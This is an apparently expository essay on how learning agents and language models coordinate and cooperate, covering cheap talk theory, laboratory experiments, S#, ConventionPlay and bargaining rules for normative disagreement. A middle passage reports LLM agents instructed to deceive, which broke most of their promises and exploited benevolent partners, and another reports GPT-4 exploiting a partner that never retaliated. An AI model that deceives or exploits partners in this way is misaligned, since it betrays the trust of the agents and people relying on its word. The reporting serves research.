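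The method assumes that the group is in equilibrium, which rules out most behaviour and makes a few observations much more informative. To cooperate in equilibrium in a social dilemma, the observed players would have to use conditional strategies, but the policies in these experiments have no memory of past moves. A designer could instead train a policy on pooled rewards and give it to a conditional cooperator as a model of cooperative behaviour.

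### Language models that do not adjust

Early language models could often identify what a partner was doing without adjusting to it. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, published in its final form in 2025, tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation in ten-round games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, and a lone defector got 10. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated throughout and earned 80 points each. With a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. It earned 90 points and its partner 10. Because the partner never retaliated, GPT-4 earned more this way than the 72 points it would have earned by cooperating again. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

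In Battle of the Sexes, when both players chose the same option, the player who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite while its partner alternated, so GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85. The researchers found that GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves. When they asked it to do so before choosing its own move, it coordinated better, including with people.

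Some newer models do use the history of play, as in the ten-round Cat & Dog and Overcooked V2, where nobody gains by defecting.

### When both players adapt

GPT-4 insisted on its own choice, but adapting too readily can be just as harmful. Suppose two players have chosen A and B, and each switches to what the other just played. They play B and A, then A and B again, and never match. If each waits for the other to switch, they stay at A and B. Goyal and Janssen point out that sophisticated learners can remain stuck in this second pattern forever, since each can always expect the other to switch in the next round.

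The players match only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability p, they match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. Two identical players therefore do best by choosing at random, with equal probability, between the two options just tried. If both switch 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of rounds and fail more than four more times on average before matching.

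Training can produce such overeager agents. A common method is to train many partners by self-play, each with a fixed convention, and then train one agent to do well with all of them. That agent learns to follow, because none of its partners ever followed it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) shows that such an agent can do badly with another adaptive agent. In the paper's game Task-Relay, two agents can build an object in five ways, using various tools. When all five were equally good, agents from one earlier method scored 88 out of 100 with fixed partners and 9 with adaptive ones. In the adaptive pairs, each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to choose.

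*ConventionPlay*, published in October 2026, adds partners with limited flexibility to the training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a population of agents by self-play, each with one convention.
2. Measure how well they play with each other, and group agents with similar results. Each group counts as a convention.
3. Train adaptive agents, each on a random selection of the conventions, so that it can follow some but not all of them.
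4. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

The final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has. It learns to try a valuable convention, see whether the partner follows, and defer to the partner if not. The table shows average scores in the versions where every convention has a different value. It compares *ConventionPlay*, using the better of two ways of grouping agents, with the best of seven other agents in each case.

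| Game | Fixed partners: best other | Fixed partners: *ConventionPlay* | Adaptive partners: best other | *ConventionPlay* with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game, 20 rounds | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at one of six landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The gains are largest with adaptive partners, especially in Task-Relay, where one player has to commit first. Trying out conventions hurts performance when the partner can't change. With a partner fixed on the least valuable option of the matching game, the agent kept testing alternatives for three to six rounds, while most others adopted the partner's choice within one to three. Sriraman and colleagues say the loss with fixed partners is usually 0–5%.

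Wasting a few rounds out of twenty does little harm, but in Hanabi three wrong cards end the game, and two cars that meet head-on may not get another try. Learning from a partner is also slower when a game allows many conventions, and Sriraman and colleagues tested only small numbers of them. Their way of grouping agents also assumes that two agents with the same convention are compatible, but they may not be if they have to take different roles and the game doesn't assign those roles.

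The players in these tests share their rewards, so a partner that doesn't change its convention can't change it. A partner with its own preferences could pretend to be unable to change. If it kept to its favourite convention for six rounds, an agent trained this way might conclude that the partner can't adapt, and adopt that convention for the rest of the game.

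## Does communication solve the coordination problem?

Players who can talk don't have to rely on luck to choose matching strategies. The two workshops could agree on millimetres in one telephone call. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention communication as a possible solution, and Lerer and Peysakhovich call explicit signalling an important direction for agents like amTFT. Economists have studied the idea since the 1980s as cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that can be sent without changing the payoffs. Such a message matters only if it changes what the listener expects, so the listener needs a reason to believe it.

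### When a message is credible

Some economists dismiss cheap talk because anybody can lie, while others assume that it always leads to an efficient equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both views. They apply two tests to a message about the speaker's plans:

- The message is self-committing if a speaker who thinks the listener believes it does best by carrying out the plan.
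- The message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together. They get 3 points each if they meet at any of three good restaurants and 1 point each if they meet at the diner by the station. If they miss each other, a player at a restaurant gets nothing and a player at the diner loses 2 points. Suppose Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she does best to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would have no reason to send him to the second restaurant. Her message passes both tests, and they get 3 points each.

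Without talking, they could guess among the three restaurants and get 1 point each on average, or treat the diner as a focal point and also get 1 point each. Agents trained with Other-Play accept a similar loss when they pull the distinctive lever. Farrell and Rabin argue that focal points are seldom the best option, because they exist before the problem arises and fit it only by chance.

The choice between A and B in the matching game works like the choice of restaurant. If the players have the same interests and a common language, a single message from one of them solves the coordination problem.

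### Aumann's objection

A message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a Stag Hunt between Artemis and Calliope:

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 points by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because that gets her 8 points instead of 7. She would announce a stag hunt either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that Calliope therefore learns nothing from the announcement.

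Calliope also has good reason to be careful. If Artemis hunts stag with probability q, Calliope expects 9q points from hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if q is above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but suspect that talking would still help a lot. Much depends on when Artemis decides. Her announcement is worthless if she has already chosen rabbits, but if she decides only after speaking and thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to hunt stag.

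The objection doesn't apply to the choice between A and B in the matching game. A player who intends to play A gains nothing if the partner expects B.

### Players who prefer different conventions

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied a business version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two firms consider entering a market with room for only one. He found that cheap talk helps the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

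In the example used earlier, each player gets 3 points for matching on their own favourite, 2 for matching on the other's and 0 for a mismatch. Without talking, the players match 48% of the time and expect 1.2 points each.

Now suppose both players announce a choice at the same moment before they play. If they name the same option, they both choose it. Neither has a reason to break this agreement, because a match is an equilibrium. If they name different options, they ignore the announcements and play as they would have without talking, which is worth 1.2 points each.

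Let p be the probability that a player names its own favourite. The partner then compares two announcements:

1. If the partner names its own favourite, it gets 1.2 points when the first player also insists and 3 points when the first player gives way. On average, this is 1.2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 1.8p.
2. If the partner gives way, it gets 2 points when the first player insists and 1.2 points when both give way. On average, this is 2p + 1.2(1 − p) = 1.2 + 0.8p.

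In a symmetric equilibrium, both announcements must have the same expected payoff, so 3 − 1.8p = 1.2 + 0.8p. This gives p = 9/13, or about 69%, and an expected payoff of about 1.75 points.

The players agree if exactly one of them gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 9/13 × 4/13, or about 43%. In the other 57% of cases they guess and match 48% of the time, which adds about 27 percentage points and brings the total to about 70%.

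The same calculation works for more rounds of announcements. If v is what each player expects when a round ends in disagreement, then the expected payoff before that round is

(6 − v²)/(5 − 2v).

| Rounds of announcements | Chance that a player insists in the first round | Chance of a match | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 69% | 70% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 1.96 |
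| 3 | 96% | 80% | 2.00 |

Further rounds of talk add almost nothing to the payoff, because players who know they can try again insist on their favourite more often. The payoff approaches 2 points, which is what a player gets by letting the other have its favourite. Farrell and Rabin cite a general result of this kind, which Rabin proved in 1994, that with enough rounds of talk each player can expect at least what it would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium.

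If the players had no preference between the options, they would do much better. Two players who announce A or B at random agree half the time, so each round of talk halves the chance that they end up mismatched.

The player who gives way must also gain something from a match. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell's model depends on a firm preferring its rival's entry to an empty market. If giving way earned 0 points instead of 2, neither player would have a reason to do it, and talking would achieve nothing.

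One-way talk avoids the conflict. If only player 1 may speak, it names Bach, player 2 follows, and they match every time. As Charness notes, the outcome depends on which player sends the message. The speaker gets 3 points and the listener gets 2, but the listener still does as well as it would with unlimited two-way talk. The players must know who speaks, and each would like to be the speaker.

### Messages in the laboratory

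Four economists tested these predictions with people. In Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, players could state which action they planned to take. Some games allowed no messages, some allowed one player to send a message, and others allowed both players to send messages in one round or three. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, gives the results together with those of a later experiment by the same team on the Stag Hunt. The table shows how often players coordinated, which in the Stag Hunt means coordinating on the better equilibrium:

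| Game | No messages | One-way | Two-way, one round | Two-way, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 41% | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Stag Hunt | almost 0% | 53% | 90% | – |

In Battle of the Sexes, when only one player could send messages, the players nearly always coordinated on the outcome that player preferred. Two-way messages helped less, and extra rounds improved coordination only slightly. Crawford considers the results very close to what Farrell's theory predicts. The percentages depend on the payoffs, so they need not match those in the worked example.

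The order is reversed in the Stag Hunt, where two-way messages work better than one-way messages. Both hunters already want the same outcome, but each needs to know that the other will not play safe, and a one-way message reassures only the listener. *Communication in coordination games*, which Cooper and the same coauthors published in 1992, reports the same pattern in a game where one option was safer than the other. Two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, while one-way messages did not always do so. When the game instead included an extra cooperative option, one-way messages made the better equilibrium more common, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

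These Stag Hunt results don't refute Aumann, because they come from a game in which a player who hunts hare earns the same whatever the partner does and so has no reason to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose experiments Crawford also describes, compared this game with one in which a hare hunter gains if the partner hunts stag. People announced a stag hunt equally often in both games, but the announcements were far less credible in the second. Aumann's argument therefore describes a real weakness of cheap talk, but it applies only when a liar stands to gain.

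Communication can also help when more than two people must coordinate. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, found that communicating before play made the best equilibrium easier to reach in games where each player's payoff depends on a statistic of the group's choices, such as the lowest number anyone picks.

### Machines that talk to people

An algorithm needs some connection between its messages and its behaviour if its partner is to make use of them. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built this connection into an algorithm called S# ("S sharp"), which plays repeated games with people and other programs. It works in a loop:

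1. From the description of the game, S# computes a set of strategies. Several of these aim at different compromises between the players and punish a partner who deviates.
2. It keeps the strategies that could earn at least its aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently considers achievable.
3. Among those, it looks for strategies that fit the plan its partner last proposed.
4. It picks one, follows it for several rounds and sends ready-made messages that describe it.
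5. It moves its aspiration level towards the payoff it has just received and starts again.

S# therefore has several ways to cooperate, and a message from the partner can determine which one it uses.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, either with each other or with S#. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which each player does best by insisting while the other yields, but both do worst if both insist. Players could not see who their partner was. When they could exchange messages at the start of each round, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a person.

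Two copies of S# cooperated as often without messages as two people did with messages. When the copies could exchange messages, they cooperated much more consistently. Crandall and colleagues say people cooperated less than these copies because they often abandoned cooperation after it had begun, which almost always reduced their own payoff, and because a sizeable share of them broke promises. S# usually did what it proposed, because its messages came from the strategy it was about to follow. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people would have cooperated nearly as often as S# if they had been equally honest and loyal.

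The doubling may have occurred because messages made people more willing to cooperate, because they helped willing people choose the same plan, or both. The overall rate does not separate these effects. Crandall and colleagues found that pairs with messages reached two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner, but either effect could explain this.

### Messages between language models

Recent experiments with language models mostly show that communication makes agents more willing to cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four agents play a Stag Hunt, with or without each agent sending a one-word message. With messages, the cooperation rate rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs from the same model families. All the agents must hunt stag to get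 the best outcome, so there is only one way to cooperate. The messages reassured the agents that the others would do their part, but the agents did not have to choose a convention.

The same models also played a ten-round public goods game, in which agents contribute tokens to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 in one version and by 4 in the other:

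| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, agents contributed more when they could talk but earned less, because those who announced that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. If the four agents split the pot equally, as is usual in such games, a contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to its owner at the lower multiplier but a whole token at the higher one, where an agent loses nothing by contributing. Messages raised payoffs only at the higher multiplier, where agents had little reason to break their word.

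In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) provide some evidence that communication improves matching. They had copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10%. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. After that, one agent returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and both defected from round 20 on. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both returned to cooperation in round 18.

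The agents in the silent game had trouble coordinating their timing, since each was sometimes willing to cooperate but not in the same rounds. Across all games, messages raised from 9% to 22% the chance that a neutral agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection. Part of this increase may again come from greater willingness to cooperate, because neutral agents also followed more forgiving strategies when they could talk.

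Messages helped honest agents, but they also helped some dishonest ones. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues told agents to deceive, the agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents. Partners could respond by defecting in the two-player game, but in a four-player game, where agents either harvest apples or clean up so that apples keep growing, the others could not exclude a deceiver. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

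Messages also lowered the total payoff in two kinds of group with no deceiver. In groups of one benevolent and three neutral agents, the payoff fell from 9.38 to 8.38 points per round because too many agents cleaned and left apples unharvested. Talking made these agents more willing to do their share but did not help them divide the roles.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models on ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two other games. Without messages, agents changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time, and many switched every round. With messages, the figure fell to 18.9%. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

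Much of this gain has little to do with strategy. Agents also kept switching in the game Harmony, where cooperating is the best move whatever the partner does. Only one of the four games, Snowdrift, has more than one cooperative pair. Two drivers can clear a blocked road together, or one can clear it while the other waits. With Lorè and colleagues' payoffs, they get 6 points in total if either or both cooperate and 0 if neither does. Two agents who each expect the other to clear the road therefore get nothing. Messages helped here too, by moving more pairs towards clearing the road together.

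*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used the same four games and found no such pattern. In 26,880 games between agents based on four language models, messages often changed the outcome, but the direction and size of the change depended on the model. Messages tended to lower cooperation when the prompt gave at least one agent a selfish personality.

None of these four studies used a game like Bach or Stravinsky (also called Battle of the Sexes), where willing players have to choose between conventions that favour different sides. Messages might well help there, since several of the smaller models tested by Sinishaw and colleagues did badly in that game without them. The models in the four studies were small or at least a generation old, so stronger models may make better use of messages.

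### Shared signals and mediators

Players can also coordinate without talking if they see the same random signal. In Bach or Stravinsky, they can use a coin toss that both see to decide which concert to attend. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a player who deviates alone gets nothing.

This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974. A device or a mediator picks a pair of actions according to known probabilities and recommends to each player its part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the recommendation, provided that the other does too. Let q(a₁, a₂) be the probability of recommending the pair (a₁, a₂), and let u₁ be player 1's payoff. The condition for player 1 is that, for every recommended action a₁ and every alternative a₁′,

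Σ q(a₁, a₂) × [u₁(a₁, a₂) − u₁(a₁′, a₂)] ≥ 0,

where the sum covers all of player 2's actions a₂. The condition for player 2 has the same form. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's recommendation reveals nothing about the other's.

A mediator who gives each player its recommendation in private can sometimes achieve more than a public coin. Chicken is the standard example:

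| | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Insist** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The total is highest if both players yield, but then each would gain by insisting alone. A coin that decides who insists gives each player 4.5 points on average. A mediator can raise this to 5 by picking one of the three outcomes other than both insisting, with equal probability, and privately telling each player only their own move. A player told to yield knows that the partner is equally likely to have been told to yield or to insist. Yielding then earns 4 points on average and insisting 3.5, so the player yields. A player told to insist knows that the partner will yield, and so insists. If the mediator announced both recommendations publicly, a player who learned that both should yield would insist instead.

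People follow public recommendations if these are sensible. In an experiment that Crawford describes, players could not talk but received a non-binding suggestion of which equilibrium to play. When the game had three equally good and fair equilibria, a suggestion raised the coordination rate from 40% to 98%. Players followed suggestions of inefficient equilibria only 17–25% of the time and suggestions of unfair ones 16% of the time.

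Two players who can talk don't need a mediator to toss a coin. Farrell and Rabin describe a method in which each player says "odd" or "even" at the same time. If the words match, they play one equilibrium, and if not, they play the other. A player who picks a word at random makes both equilibria equally likely, whatever the partner says. But Farrell and Rabin doubt that people in a Battle of the Sexes would agree to this by themselves, and expect each to argue for the equilibrium they prefer.

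### Agreements that nobody enforces

Players can use a shared signal to choose a convention, but the signal can't make them cooperate in the A/B/D game. D is strictly dominant, so a player told to play A or B does better by playing D. In every correlated equilibrium, therefore, both players always play D.

Conversation has the same limit. Even if the two workshops agree on millimetres, each earns more by selling the other's drawings than by building its half, so the promise to play A is not self-committing. It is also not self-signalling, because a workshop that plans to defect also wants its partner to cooperate.

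Talking helps even two players who would have cooperated anyway, because they get 3 points each instead of the 1.5 they average by guessing between A and B. It also reduces the gain from defecting against a willing partner from 2.5 points to 1. Farrell and Rabin add that people often treat a Prisoner's Dilemma with moderate stakes as if it were a coordination game, in which they want to cooperate as long as the other player does. For such people, a promise to cooperate can be self-committing.

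Repetition can enforce an agreement. If the players agree on grim triggers that demand A, cooperating is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is at least 1/3. Players who search for a convention by trial and error need a γ of about 0.61 or more. Talking therefore makes cooperation possible for players whose γ lies between these two values.

The proposal itself may still be a trick. A player that proposes the agreement and then defects in the first round gets 4 points, instead of the 1 it would get if both defected from the start. After that, both defect and it gets 1 point per round, as it would have anyway. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about a firm that invites its rival to restrict output. The invitation is self-committing but not self-signalling. It could become self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat much worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate.

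Changing the rewards, as in the example based on Willis and colleagues' work, can also make an agreement worth keeping. The players then need only one message or coin toss to choose between A and B.

### What a message means

All these arguments depend on the listener understanding the message. Farrell and Rabin point out that every game with cheap talk also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker makes meaningless noises, the listener ignores them, and neither can gain by changing alone. The words are also arbitrary. In another of their examples, a job applicant could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, and this would work if the employer knew the code.

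A code is itself a convention, so a listener will misunderstand a speaker who has learned the opposite code, as in the failed game of Cat & Dog.

The same difficulty can affect shared signals. *Coordination via correlation* (2016) distinguishes direct devices, whose messages name the actions to take, from indirect ones, whose messages have no meaning at first. Players who see an indirect signal, such as the coloured die in Le Pargneux and colleagues' button-pressing experiment, still have to settle what each colour means.

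Farrell and Rabin think that babbling is unrealistic for people who share a language. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. People can also develop a code without a shared language. Crawford describes experiments in which researchers scrambled message labels so that participants had no common language. Informative communication usually emerged anyway, but more slowly. The researchers also found it hard to stop participants from bringing a common language into the laboratory.

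In a game with many steps, a common language may still be too coarse. The workshops only need to agree on "millimetres", but a full plan for a shared kitchen would have to cover thousands of situations. When a round consists of many moves, S# sends general messages such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves its partner to work out the details. Such messages helped an early version of S# earn more with people in a block-sharing game, where the cooperative solution was to take turns getting the best blocks, but they may not stop two cooks from reaching for the same pan.

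The listener must also be able to act on a message. An amTFT agent that has learned only the pair (A, A) could receive a clear proposal to play B and have no policy for carrying it out. To use messages, it would need a policy for each convention a partner might propose. S# has such policies, and Stastny and colleagues gave them to their modified amTFT.

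## What if the ways of cooperating favour different players?

Clear messages and a policy for every convention are not enough if the players want different conventions. In the A/B/D game, neither player minds whether they use A or B, but in many real agreements the players do have a preference. Two firms may both profit from a joint project, for example, but one contract would pay the first firm more and another would pay the second firm more. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several efficient equilibria and the players' preferences over them conflict. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

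Their main example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are efficient equilibria. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky.

If cooperation means maximising the total, this game poses no coordination problem. Bach gives 5 points in total and Stravinsky 4, so (Bach, Bach) is the only cooperative pair and exchangeability holds trivially. But player 2 gets only a fifth of the total and may ask why the total should decide. The sum is only one possible welfare function, and others give different answers:

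- The sum of the rewards favours Bach, by 5 to 4.
- The reward of the worst-off player favours Stravinsky, by 2 to 1.
- The product of the rewards is 4 for either match. If both players follow a fair coin that they can both see, they expect 3 and 1.5 points, and the product rises to 4.5.

An even lottery between the two matches gives the highest product of the players' expected points. If the players choose Bach with probability p, they expect 2 + 2p and 2 − p points. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = ½.

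Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where designers train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Suppose player 1's designer uses the sum of the players' rewards and player 2's designer uses the reward of the worst-off player. Both agents get nothing, even though each follows a defensible idea of cooperation.

Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. In another example, one equilibrium gives payoffs of (15, 10) and the other gives (1, 11). An impartial welfare function ranks an outcome the same if the players' payoffs are swapped, so it ranks (1, 11) level with (11, 1). Both players get more from (15, 10) than from (11, 1), so any impartial function that favours gains for both players ranks (15, 10) above (1, 11). Player 2 therefore can't use such a function to justify demanding 11.

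### Four rules and their properties

Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected rewards and d₁ and d₂ what they get if they fail to agree, which is 0 each in this game. The four best-known rules are:

- The utilitarian rule maximises V₁ + V₂.
- The egalitarian rule picks the efficient outcome with the highest value of the smaller gain, V₁ − d₁ or V₂ − d₂.
- The Nash rule maximises the product (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂).
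- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the efficient outcome where the ratio of the two gains is closest to the ratio of the largest gains each player could hope for.

The largest possible gains in the example are 4 and 2. The coin gives gains of 3 and 1.5, which are in the same ratio, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects the coin.

Theorists compare such rules by their axioms, the general properties that a fair rule might be expected to have:

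| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen outcome is efficient | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Swapping the players makes no difference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rescaling one player's payoffs makes no difference | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adding an outcome that the rule doesn't choose makes no difference | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Raising the payoffs of an outcome leaves nobody worse off | no | partly | partly | no |

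The third property matters if nobody can compare one player's points with the other's. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten changes the payoffs of the two matches to (4, 10) and (2, 20). The utilitarian rule now chooses Stravinsky and the egalitarian rule chooses Bach, the reverse of before. The other two rules still choose the coin. The utilitarian rule makes sense only if the players' rewards are comparable.

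For the fourth property, suppose a third concert would give 0 points to player 1 and 3 to player 2 if they both attended. Under the Nash rule, the players would still flip the coin. But player 2's largest possible gain has risen from 2 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now selects Bach 20% of the time and Stravinsky 80%. Player 1's expected score falls from 3 points to 2.4, even though the players never attend the third concert.

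The Nash rule fails the last property. If player 1's reward for Stravinsky rises from 2 to 2.8, the rule stops flipping the coin and always chooses Stravinsky. Player 1 then gets 2.8 points, less than the 3 it expected before its payoff improved. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules have this property, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule guarantees it only while the players' largest possible gains stay the same, as the third concert shows. The egalitarian rule guarantees only that the smaller of the two gains won't fall.

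None of the four rules has every property, so designers can reasonably disagree about which to use. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) describes fairness as dependent on context and compares all four rules as ways to select a joint strategy for two agents with separate routes to plan, without choosing one rule.

### Why symmetric games are easier

Symmetric games are easier because designers who use different rules can accept the same outcome. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the two matches give rewards of (3, 2) and (2, 3). Choosing between them with a shared fair coin raises the smaller expected reward from 2 to 2.5 and the product from 6 to 6.25, and it gives both players the same share of their largest possible gain. The total stays at 5. The coin is therefore the best option under three of the four rules and ties for best under the utilitarian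 rule.

The players still need the coin, or some other signal they can both see, to coordinate. Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and such an equilibrium can serve as a focal point. In this game, that equilibrium favours neither player, but they mismatch more than half the time.

### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues designed their experiments with separately trained agents to test the effect of normative disagreement. They used four games:

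| Repeated game | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do reasonable rules disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coins | yes | no |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes |
| Asymmetric Coins | yes | yes |

The researchers trained the cooperative policy of each amTFT agent on one of two welfare functions. One was the sum of rewards. The other subtracted a penalty for inequality:

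V₁ + V₂ − β × expected value of |e₁ − e₂|,

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the players' rewards that give recent ones more weight, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Other agents used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent accounts for how a change in its own policy would alter its partner's next learning step. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted the trained agents by the outcomes they reached.

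To score each pair fairly, the researchers used whichever welfare function gave it the highest score. A score of 0 meant cooperation failed, and 1 meant the pair reached the best outcome under at least one welfare function.

The large losses in the two asymmetric games occurred when paired agents had different welfare functions. Separately trained agents with the same function did only slightly worse than agents trained together. LOLA agents were not given different rules, but in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, some runs still settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky.

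The slight loss between agents with the same welfare function suggests that sharing one doesn't make their policies fully exchangeable. For example, two agents whose welfare function favours equal rewards might take turns in different orders.

The researchers excluded some failed training runs. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, some amTFT agents trained on the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and in asymmetric Coins, some pairs of LOLA agents never learned to collect coins. The scores therefore come from agents that had learned roughly what their designers intended. The LOLA results for asymmetric Coins are also a weak test of disagreement, because nearly all the agents reached fairly equal outcomes.

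### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to make agents norm-adaptive. A norm, in their sense, specifies how to behave, how to recognise a violation and how to respond to one. A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version of amTFT has a set W of acceptable welfare functions and works as follows:

1. It picks a function from W, at random or by preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
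2. If its partner does something unexpected, it checks whether the move fits another function in W. If so, it picks again from W.
3. If the move is a defection under every function in W, it punishes the partner.

Suppose two such agents play asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, both accept both rules, and each picks again with equal probabilities after every mismatch. Like players who guess between two options, they fail in one round on average before they settle on a concert. If they have only one acceptable rule in common, they keep picking until both choose it. In the experiments with this game, coordination failed only when the agents had no acceptable rule in common.

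The scores for asymmetric Coins show the same benefit, with one complication:

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts the sum only | Second agent accepts the inequality-averse function only | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **The inequality-averse function only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent uses the sum and the second uses the inequality-averse function, they score 0.12. If the first agent accepts both functions, the score rises to 0.91, and if only the second does, it rises to 0.69.

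But when the agents swap rules, they score 0.92 without any flexibility, probably because only the less favoured player has a reason to take extra coins for itself. If that player was trained on the sum, it never takes any, so its partner has nothing to punish.

### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

A flexible agent is easier to exploit. If one agent accepts both rules and its partner accepts only its own preferred rule, both follow the partner's rule. Stastny and colleagues raise this objection to their own remedy. The objection also applies to agents that infer a partner's weights and adjust to them.

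The objection looks worse from the designers' point of view. Suppose each designer can either build an agent that accepts both concerts or one that insists on its favourite forever. The average payoffs per round in a long game, calculated by hand from the rules above, are:

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

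This is a game of Chicken, so the designers now face the bargaining problem instead of their agents. In the equilibrium where both designers randomise, each insists one time in three. Both therefore insist one time in nine, and their agents then get nothing. The expected payoffs are about 2.67 and 1.33, slightly less than the coin would give.

Better engineering can't remove the conflict. Suppose player 1's agent follows its half of an equilibrium that leads to Bach, and player 2's agent follows its half of one that leads to Stravinsky. Player 1 can't get more than 2 points per round, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from the Stravinsky equilibrium. For the same reason, player 2 can't get more than 1. Together they get at most 3 points per round, while either concert would give them at least 4. An agent that does better than this with partners of both kinds can't be in equilibrium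 with all of them, so some partner could gain by exploiting it. Stastny and colleagues point out that this remains true if the agents can communicate.

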